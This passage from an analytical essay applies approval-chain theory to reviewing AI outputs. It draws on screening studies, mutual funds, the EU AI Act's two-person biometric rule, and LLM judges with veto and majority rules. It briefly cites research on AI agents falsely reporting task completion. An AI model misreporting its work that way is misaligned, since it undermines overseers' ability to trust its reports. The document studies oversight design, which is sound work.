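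Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 1.7 needless recalls per cancer, compared with 6.5 for the second reader in Coolen's study. However, the other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and recalled a slightly lower share of women. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI and tended to use it more on scans that looked normal, which the researchers had to adjust for.

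In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, AI acted as an extra reader and sent 1,345 cases to further human review. Reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, so there were 4 needless recalls for each cancer found. Checking only suspicious approvals seems to cause fewer false rejections than giving another reviewer a veto over every item.

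### Csaszar's study of mutual funds

When a mutual fund buys a stock, the purchase counts as an approval, and the stock's later return shows whether the approval was a mistake. Regulators require funds to disclose their holdings, so researchers can also see which stocks a fund passed over. In *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, Csaszar (2012) used these disclosures for what he called the first large-sample test of Sah and Stiglitz's model.

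He studied 609 American funds, which made 153,457 purchases over ten quarters from late 2004 to early 2007. To find out how each fund made decisions, he read the descriptions published by Morningstar, an investment research firm. Some funds had one manager. Others divided the money among managers who each bought stocks independently, which he treated as parallel review. He classified the rest as unanimous, a form of serial review. If a description named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, he assumed they all had to agree.

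For each fund, Csaszar compiled a list of stocks it might have bought, based on its holdings over the previous seven quarters. A stock was good if its return in the next quarter was at least the average for that list. He separately totaled the losses on bad stocks the fund bought and the gains on good stocks it didn't buy, then compared both totals with those of 100,000 random portfolios containing the same number of stocks from the same list. The scores below show how many standard deviations, on average, each group was above or below the random portfolios.

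| Decision structure | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Missed gains | Losses on bad stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| One manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Independent managers | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

As Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts, funds with independent managers bought more stocks than funds that required unanimity, missed fewer gains and had more losses. With controls for the fund's size, risk and type, each error score still differed by about 0.15 standard deviations. Csaszar estimates that reducing one error by this much would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. But structure and the controls together explained less than 3% of the variation in either error.

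The results for single managers fit the theory less clearly. Single managers should buy more stocks than a unanimous team, but the averages were almost the same, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

For every structure, the two error scores add up to roughly zero, so no structure did better overall than random selection. We would expect this if managers can barely tell good stocks from bad ones. When p1 and p2 are nearly equal, changing the approval rule changes how much a fund buys but does little to improve its choices.

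#### What else could explain the fund results

The error scores may not measure quite what the theory describes. Because the random portfolios contain as many stocks as the fund bought, a fund can't lower its missed gains score just by buying more. With the number of purchases fixed, each additional good stock means one fewer bad stock, so if the scores only counted mistakes, both errors would fall together. Funds with independent managers could do better on one score and worse on the other only because the scores also depend on the size of the gains and losses. In effect, these funds bought stocks whose prices moved more in both directions. They may have done so because volatile stocks divide opinion and a divided team buys them only if one approval is enough, or because they prefer riskier stocks for some other reason.

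The funds also did not choose their structures at random. *Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry* finds that centralised funds favour companies that investors can judge from hard information, while decentralised funds favour companies whose assessment depends more on soft information. Csaszar's comparison with random portfolios adjusts for differences in the lists of stocks that funds buy from, but not for differences in which stocks they prefer within a list.

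Independent managers may not be parallel reviewers in the model's sense either. If five managers each have a fifth of the money and pick about ten stocks, the fund will own many stocks even if no manager considers a stock that a colleague rejected. Each purchase also commits only part of the fund, whereas an approval in the model commits the whole organisation.

The classification of funds is another weakness. Where Morningstar's text gave no details, some of the teams classified as "unanimous" may have let each manager act alone. Patel and Sarkissian (2012), in *To Group or Not to Group?*, found that Morningstar's data on management structure differed from another major database's by an average of 20% a year. Random misclassification would usually make the differences between structures look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created them.

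Csaszar found no significant effect of structure on errors in selling. He takes this as evidence against hidden differences between the funds, which should affect both buying and selling. Managers told him that they discuss purchases carefully but often sell semi-automatically, for example when a price falls to a preset level. If so, the approval rule would matter only for purchases. His argument is somewhat persuasive, but a preference for volatile stocks could also mainly affect what a fund buys.

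A later study by Patel, Sarkissian and Xia, described in Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*, found that egalitarian teams earned higher returns and chose stocks better than hierarchical ones. This differs from Csaszar's finding that structure made no difference to total error, but the two studies classify funds differently. An egalitarian team may still require everyone to agree before it buys, which would make it a chain in Sah and Stiglitz's terms.

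## Human reviewers over AI outputs

If an AI system is reliable, the people who check its work see few bad items. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 990 of them good, and a chain of reviewers checks them. As in the running example, each reviewer approves 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones, and reviewers err independently.

| Reviewer | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs stopped | Good outputs rejected per bad one stopped |
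|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | 89 | 1.6 | 56 |
| Third | 80 | 0.3 | 250 |

When 900 of the 1,000 items were good, the figures in the last column were about 1.1, 5 and 23. Each is now 11 times larger, because there are 99 good items for each bad one instead of 9. If reviews are free and a bad output does 30 times as much harm as a good one does good, the best chain has three reviewers in the old pool but only one in the new pool. Adding reviewers as an AI system improves is therefore a mistake, unless the organisation is also giving the system more dangerous work.

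A false rejection may do little harm, though, because an AI system can often produce a replacement in seconds. If replacing a rejected output loses a fifth of the gain from a good one, a bad output does 150 times as much harm as a false rejection, and a second reviewer becomes worthwhile again. The figures also depend heavily on how often reviewers reject good outputs. If reviewers rejected 1% of them instead of 10%, the second reviewer would reject only about 6 good outputs for each bad one they stopped.

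### When one bad output is catastrophic

Now suppose that each good output adds one unit of value and each bad one subtracts 10,000. A chain of three reviewers approves 722 good outputs and 0.08 bad ones on average, so the expected harm of 800 units exceeds the gain of 722. The best chain has five reviewers and a net value of 553 units. Adding a sixth reviewer and requiring only five approvals raises the net value to 717, because one mistaken rejection no longer blocks a good output.

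But these results hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose that one bad output in 100 has a flaw that no reviewer can detect from the available evidence. An average of 0.1 such flaws will get past review in every 1,000 outputs, however many reviewers there are. Their expected harm of 1,000 exceeds the gain from all 990 good outputs. In that case, the organisation should keep the system away from that task or find a test that exposes the hidden flaws.

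### How people respond to right and wrong AI answers

The running example's approval rates may be too optimistic for people who check AI systems. In many experiments, researchers show people an AI's answer to a question and record whether they follow it. If we treat the answer as the item under review, following a correct answer counts as approving a good item, and following a wrong one counts as a false approval.

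*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of its right answers and 56.2% of its wrong ones. With another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The interface changed how often people followed the AI, but did not detectably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If two people with the lower rates reviewed each answer independently and either could veto it, they would reject 54% of the right answers and still approve 32% of the wrong ones.

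Expertise helps reviewers somewhat when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors gave a wrong answer 66.0% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, but a control group without AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. These figures may not carry over to clinics, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

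AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know, which matters if an organisation relies on reviewers to escalate doubtful cases. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost never declined to answer. When they had no financial reason to be accurate, they answered more questions than people without AI but were right about a third as often.

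The results are better in some settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked legal requirements with an AI assistant. They caught most of its mistakes, and its right recommendations helped them more than its wrong ones hurt them. Checking a court file against a list of requirements may be easier than judging whether a stranger's prediction is right.

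*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI. The running example's reviewers would also make a system that is right 99% of the time less accurate, with 101 mistakes per 1,000 outputs instead of 10. But accuracy counts false approvals and false rejections equally, and the reviewers would still be worth having if a bad output did more than about 12 times as much harm as a good one did good.

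#### Effort, rewards and rare errors

Reviewers can often approve an AI output with one click, but have to write an explanation or a correction to reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. People who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An organisation could avoid this by letting reviewers reject an output without fixing it.

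Paying reviewers for accuracy is a less certain remedy. Bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that redesigned incentives significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. Beck and colleagues also found that people sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably, so the choice of reviewer may matter as much as the payment.

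Reviewers may also miss a larger share of bad outputs as the AI improves. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If bad outputs fell from 10% to 1% of the total, reviewers who used to approve 20% of them might approve 30% or 40%. Airports counter the effect by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans. An organisation could likewise plant known errors among AI outputs, which would also let it measure its reviewers' false approval rate. However, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites evidence that planted defects can make detection look better than it is.

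### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another possible remedy is to have people record their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people did this, and only about half switched when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's first answers, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

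| Study | AI answers counted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | All | 23% to 32% | 56% to 65% |
| *AI Knows Best?* | All wrong labels | – | 66% to 76% |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | Right answers that contradicted the person's own | 49% to 53% | – |
| Berger and colleagues | Those that contradicted the person's own | 66% | 20% |

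Answering before seeing the AI's answer seems to make people more stubborn, which protects them from wrong advice but also leads them to reject correct advice. The table exaggerates the difference because its last two rows leave out everyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The studies also used different tasks. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer either before or after seeing the AI's answer.

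*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study of 27 people, found that those least confident in their first answer adopted a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. Recording reviewers' confidence along with their first answers could therefore help an organisation decide which disagreements need another reviewer.

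Berger and colleagues compared showing people an AI's advice with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. They simulated the tree by pairing recorded judgements. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advice on average, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who saw the AI's advice changed their minds.

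The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree did better overall if accepting a wrong AI answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one. By these averages, advice would be better if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three times as harmful.

This method suits questions that a person can answer alone. A reviewer can't write a 2,000-line program before looking at the AI's version, but could write the tests a correct program must pass.

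### Two people who see the same recommendation

Suppose that reviewers from the running example accept half of an AI's outputs without checking them. Each then approves 60% of bad outputs. If two reviewers choose at random which outputs to skip, a chain of both approves 36% of the bad ones. But if both skip the same outputs, perhaps the ones with the most convincing explanations, the chain approves 52%, so adding the second reviewer helps little. The formula for two careful, independent reviewers gives a false approval rate of 4%.

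A shared AI recommendation can raise each reviewer's false approval rate and make their mistakes coincide. The correlation formula accounts only for the second effect, so an organisation that wants to use it must first measure approval rates while reviewers can see the AI's answer.

Agreement between such reviewers is also weak evidence that they are right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people scored a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the scores together, though a trial on one paper can't establish much. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate the quality of labels when annotators all start from the same suggestions.

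A second AI opinion can add to the problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AI systems. The teams abandoned a correct first answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both systems agreed on a wrong one.

#### One person compared with two

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. All predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Group members discussed each case online until they agreed.

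| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI predictions followed | 53% | 68% |
| Right AI predictions rejected | 37% | 24% |
| Overall accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and some used its prediction to settle disagreements. Giving two people separate vetoes would have had the opposite effect. If their errors were independent, they would have followed only about 28% of the wrong predictions and 40% of the right ones.

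*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) comes closer to testing a chain, because either of two people could catch a failure of the automated system they were monitoring. When people expected to be evaluated only as a team, each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than someone working alone. As a result, pairs did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as those working alone, and pairs did better. The system was not a modern AI model, and neither study gave people separate vetoes over the same AI outputs.

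Cymek's more recent experiments did not involve AI, but they show how much a second inspector can help when errors are rare. Participants searched 320 images, a tenth of which contained a target letter. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets and raised 1.6 false alarms on average. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 70.9% and raised 3.0 false alarms. The second inspector added about one false alarm for every eight extra targets, far better than the 56 good outputs rejected per bad one stopped in the example above. These inspectors almost never objected to a clean image, whereas the reviewers in the example reject a tenth of good outputs.

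In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, though pairs still found more targets than people working alone. Hiding the first verdict and giving reviewers individual feedback seem worth trying before paying for a third reviewer.

### The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches

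The EU's AI Act requires two human reviewers in one case, remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Either reviewer can block action on a match, so the two reviews are in series. The rule is meant to prevent false approvals, in which the organisation acts on a wrong match and the police might stop an innocent person. It can't help when the system fails to recognise someone, because the reviewers never see those cases.

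Two vetoes can make sense here because the base rate is low. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which makes about 100 wrong matches. Only 8% of the matches are right, even though the system classifies 99.9% of the people correctly. If the reviewers from the running example check these matches, the first leaves about 8 right and 20 wrong, and the second reduces these to about 7 and 4. Before rounding, the second reviewer stops about 20 wrong matches for each right one lost.

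The Act's two-person check does not apply to systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, for example to unlock a phone or enter a building. The Act also makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the check as disproportionate. These are some of the most likely uses of remote identification, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

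The rule does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the obligations for this category of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. When negotiators reached the provisional deal, Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* reported that the delay covered biometric systems.

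The Act's recitals allow one of the two people to be the system's operator. The Act does not specify whether "separately" means the second person must not know the first one's verdict. Two officers who look at the same pair of similar faces on the same screen may well make the same mistake.

### More code than people can review

AI systems can increase output faster than organisations can find reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

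| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. If each reviewed change initially had one reviewer, requiring two human reviews of every change would have taken about seven times as many reviews as before.

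The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps the human reviews the company gave up had caught few serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught most of the same ones. But developers may also leave a bad change in place and repair it later, or not notice it for months. He et al. found no sign that AI-written changes led to more bug fixes within two weeks, though their measure was coarse. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out slower damage. The company also kept no comparison group with full human review, so the study can't show what the missing reviews would have caught.

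### Sending only some outputs to more reviewers

Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, so that reviewers can focus where they are most useful.

To compare this with adding reviewers everywhere, suppose a screening rule flags 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the first example, including 7 of the 10 bad ones. The last three columns give the net value for three levels of harm from a bad output, in units of the gain from one good output.

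| Policy | Reviews | Good rejected | Bad approved | Harm 10 | Harm 100 | Harm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 | 890 | −10 | −9,010 |
| Two reviewers, flagged outputs only | 185 | 18 | 3.3 | 940 | 644 | −2,308 |
| One reviewer for everything | 1,000 | 99 | 2 | 871 | 691 | −1,109 |
| One for everything, a second for flagged outputs | 1,085 | 107 | 0.9 | 874 | 795 | 3 |
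| Two for everything | 1,893 | 188 | 0.4 | 798 | 762 | 402 |
| Three for everything | 2,695 | 268 | 0.08 | 721 | 714 | 642 |

When a bad output does 10 times as much harm as a good one does good, it is best to review only the flagged outputs. When it does 100 times as much, the best of these policies is to have one reviewer check every output and a second check the flagged ones. This takes little more than half as many reviews as having two reviewers check everything. Among flagged outputs, the second reviewer rejects about 7 good ones for each bad one stopped, but among the rest, a second reviewer would reject about 170.

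At 1,000 times, having three people review every output is best, because the three bad outputs that the rule fails to flag become the main danger. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by flagging outputs according to the damage they could do. A change to a payment system is often obviously riskier than a change to a help page, even if nobody knows whether either contains an error.

Flagging doubtful outputs is harder because it requires some sign that an output may be wrong. The AI's own confidence won't reveal its confident mistakes. Disagreement between the AI and a person who judged independently can be a better sign, but a person must then review every case. Even then, some cases are hard for both people and AI systems. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the first person only 47% of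 the time. An AI risk score is another possible sign, and the Swedish breast-screening trial used one to choose scans for a second reading.

Before an organisation stops reviewing some kind of output, it should audit a random sample. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q audits with no errors, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If the true error rate were q, that many audits would all be clean only about 5% of the time. The rule assumes that auditors catch every error, so an organisation whose auditors miss some needs a larger sample.

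If a bad output does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, q is about 0.12% for a reviewer from the running example, so the organisation needs about 2,400 clean audits. If a bad output does 10,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, it needs about 240,000. A software company could collect 2,400 clean audits within months, but few organisations could ever collect 240,000.

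## AI models as reviewers

When an organisation has more AI outputs than its staff can check, it can have another AI model give some of the verdicts. Researchers call a language model in this role an *LLM judge*. The organisation prompts the model with the task, the output under review and the standard the output should meet, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of comments that AI models had written to help students correct 366 faulty Python programs. Each judge was prompted to list the student's mistakes, compare the program with a corrected version, and mark every comment as valid or invalid, with a reason.

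### Measuring a judge's errors

An LLM judge has approval rates p1 and p2, like a human reviewer. To estimate them, an organisation needs items whose quality it already knows, either from expert labels or from tests, as with computer code. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates from a small labelled sample, then allows for the judge's errors when evaluating a model on unlabelled items.

Overall accuracy can be misleading. Experts rated about 92.5% of the comments in Jain's study as valid, so a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. A judge that approved 96% of the valid comments and caught a quarter of the invalid ones would be right only 90.7% of the time. It would still be the more useful judge if an invalid comment did more than about twice as much harm as a valid one did good. Because bad items are scarce, p2 is also hard to estimate. A thousand comments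 would include only about 75 invalid ones, so an estimated catch rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Human labels can be wrong too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 maths proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had accepted. Nine contained a critical error that the graders had missed, nine had minor flaws, and two of the rejections were baseless. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless. Where human raters disagree with each other, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking how well one rater agrees with the rest of the panel before criticising an AI judge for disagreeing with the panel.

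### Lenient and strict judges

Most of the judges in Jain's study approved over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but approved the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

Some newer models are also lenient. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* had seven models judge AI-written programs, about 80% of which were correct. The best judge, GLM-5-Turbo, approved about 98% of the correct programs and 56% of the faulty ones, as calculated from its reported accuracy and rejection rate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could detect AI agents that wrongly reported finishing a task. On one benchmark, no combination of model and prompt had an area under the curve above 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

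Other judges are too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether five models could tell if programs met their requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 36% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 74% when it also had to explain its answer. Its false approval rate fell from 3.7% to zero. The effect varied between models, and one sometimes became more lenient, so an organisation should measure a judge's error rates again whenever it changes the prompt.

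Grading is easier when each question comes with an official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions of this kind. It approved 85% of the answers that people considered correct and only 3% of those they considered incorrect.

Models can also write programs that check solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on this, and all of them were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. In the records analysed, at least 88% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. An organisation can detect this fault by running the program on a known correct solution.

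| Study | Judge and items | Good items approved | Bad items approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Most of 14 models, programming feedback | Over 96% | Over 75% |
| *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* | GLM-5-Turbo, programs | About 98% | About 56% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, maths proofs | 92% | About 34% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | A language model, GPT-4o's answers to legal questions | 85% | 3% |
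| Jin and Chen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, short programs | 74% | 2% |
| Yin and colleagues | Programs written by GPT-6 Astra, agents' solutions | 67% | At most 5% |

The table shows that "AI judges are lenient" is too broad a claim, but the tasks differ too much to use it to rank the models.

### Majority votes and vetoes

In a study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four judges reject it, did better.

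| Rule for 14 judges | Valid comments approved | Invalid comments approved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority must approve | – | 80.8% |
| Any four can veto | 95.5% | 69.1% |
| Any one can veto | At least 58% | 26% |

Committee theory predicts that a panel of lenient reviewers needs a high approval threshold. If a judge approves 96% of good items and 75% of bad ones, an approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by only 1.28, while a rejection divides them by about 6.

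Among 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid, the four-vote veto stops 23 invalid comments and rejects 42 valid ones. Giving each of the 14 judges a veto would stop another 32 invalid comments but reject up to 347 more valid ones, or up to about 11 for each additional invalid comment stopped. The 14 vetoes would stop more invalid comments if the judges shared fewer errors. If each judge independently caught 15% of the invalid comments, all 14 would miss 10% of them instead of 26%.

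Jain and colleagues chose four votes because that rule best estimated the share of each model's comments that was valid, which is a different aim from avoiding wrong verdicts. In the example, the rule wrongly approves 52 comments and wrongly rejects 42. These errors largely cancel out, so its estimate of the valid share is only one percentage point too high. An organisation that acts on each verdict should instead choose the threshold based on the stakes ratio.

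The results also depended on whether the rule counted approvals or rejections. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable, often because a judge hadn't followed the required format. The majority rule in effect counted these as rejections and misjudged the valid share by up to 14.8 percentage points. Its largest error fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired some of the data. The minority veto was much less sensitive to missing verdicts.

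Vetoes also beat majority voting when Huang and colleagues had the same model check each maths proof several times. Majority voting made almost no difference. If each check is more likely than not to miss an error, the majority will usually miss it too, but a veto needs only one check to find it. Their most efficient procedure checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops after any round that finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs approved from 92% to 85%. Leaving aside the extra checking required, that is an improvement if the stakes ratio β is above about 0.43.

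A veto involves a similar tradeoff in fact checking. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used a panel of three judges to find claims with conflicting evidence. Under majority rule, the panel caught 77% of these claims and was 78% accurate on claims with clear evidence. When any single judge could flag a conflict, the panel caught 89%, but its accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell to 67%.

A panel can also be worse than its best member. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, the best judge was right 87.2% of the time, and a majority vote of the seven judges was right 82.4% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. These comparisons somewhat favour the single judge, because the researchers chose it by its score on the same items. Still,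 an organisation with one clearly better judge may lose accuracy if it adds weaker ones with equal votes. In *SciTrue* (2026), a weighted combination of the three strongest models scored 72.2% on scientific claims, while pooling all eight models scored 66.2%.

### Estimating reliability with few labels

An organisation could give better judges more weight, but identifying them normally requires many labelled items. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) estimate reliability mostly from how often pairs of judges agree. Their system, Weaver, converts the judges' scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the judges that seem least useful and weights the rest.

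The running example shows why agreement is informative. Each reviewer approves 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones, which comes to 83% of all items when 90% are good. If two reviewers' verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 68.9% of items. In fact both approve 73.3%, because both respond to the quality of the item. If d is the gap between a reviewer's p1 and p2, and a is the base rate, then for reviewers i and j with independent errors

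P(both approve) − P(i approves) × P(j approves) = a(1 − a) dᵢ dⱼ

Three reviewers form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown gaps. In this example every pair has an excess of 4.4 percentage points, so each d is 0.7, assuming the reviewers are better than chance. A reviewer's overall approval rate equals p2 + ad, so p2 is 20% and p1 is 90%. The organisation needs labels only to estimate a, and Weaver uses labels for 1% of the questions.

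Shared errors distort the estimates because the method attributes all the extra agreement to skill. If the three reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.25, it would estimate that each approves about 5% of bad items, when the actual rate is 20%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver, with 33 verifiers (judges and scoring models), to pick the best of 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks. The chosen answer was right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.4% for the model's first answer and 72.2% for its most common one. Weighting the verifiers improved results by 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points over averaging their scores. The gain might not carry over to approving single items, because a judge that approves too much can still help rank answers if it scores right ones higher than wrong ones.

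### Where to put the person

An organisation that uses both people and AI judges has to decide who reviews first and which verdicts are final. The table combines the human reviewers from the running example with either a lenient or a strict AI judge. The lenient AI approves 96% of good items and 75% of bad ones, like many of the judges in Jain's study. The strict AI approves 70% of good items and 5% of bad ones, roughly like the checking programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote. The table assumes that all errors are independent and that 900 of the 1,000 items are good. It counts only human reviews because AI checks are cheap. Huang and colleagues paid about 0.6 US cents each time GPT-5-mini checked a proof.

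Each of the last two columns gives the good items approved, the bad items approved and the number of human reviews.

| Arrangement | AI errors that a person can correct | Lenient AI | Strict AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | – | 810 / 20 / 1,000 | 810 / 20 / 1,000 |
| AI first, person reviews its approvals | False approvals | 778 / 15 / 939 | 567 / 1 / 635 |
| AI first, person reviews its rejections | False rejections | 896 / 80 / 61 | 873 / 24 / 365 |
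| Person first, AI checks approvals, second person settles objections | False rejections | 807 / 16 / 1,037 | 786 / 5 / 1,262 |
| Two AIs, person decides if they disagree | Both kinds, but only on splits | 892 / 64 / 107 | 781 / 2 / 388 |
| Person and AI judge separately, second person decides if they disagree | Both kinds, unless the first person makes the same error | 885 / 28 / 1,184 | 842 / 6 / 1,329 |

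If a person reviews only what the AI approves, the two are in series, and the person has fewer items to review. A lenient AI rejects very few items, while a strict one rejects over a third, including 270 good items that no person sees. With the strict AI, only 5 of the 635 items that reach the person are bad, and people tend to miss bad items when they are rare.

If a person reviews only what the AI rejects, the AI's false approvals are final. This works well with the strict AI, because together they approve more good items than a person alone and only slightly more bad ones, and the person reviews about a third as many items. With the lenient AI, four-fifths of the bad items pass.

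Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, recommend this arrangement for AI-written database queries, with a unanimous panel of AI judges as the gate. They tested panels of one to six open models. Some single judges approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five approved few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. They didn't test the human stage.

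An AI gate can also fail because it isn't connected to the AI judge that flags suspected defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated gate rejected none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use those notes. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a gate rejects nothing, no statistical correction can recover the true defect rate, so the organisation has to audit some approvals.

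An AI that checks work a person has approved can catch that person's false approvals. If a second person settles the AI's objections, the AI's false rejections do less damage. The best evidence comes from the German breast-screening study, where AI alerts on cleared scans led to cancer diagnoses with few needless recalls. That AI read images, and language models may do worse on text. In the table, a second check by the lenient AI reduces false approvals only from 20 to 16.

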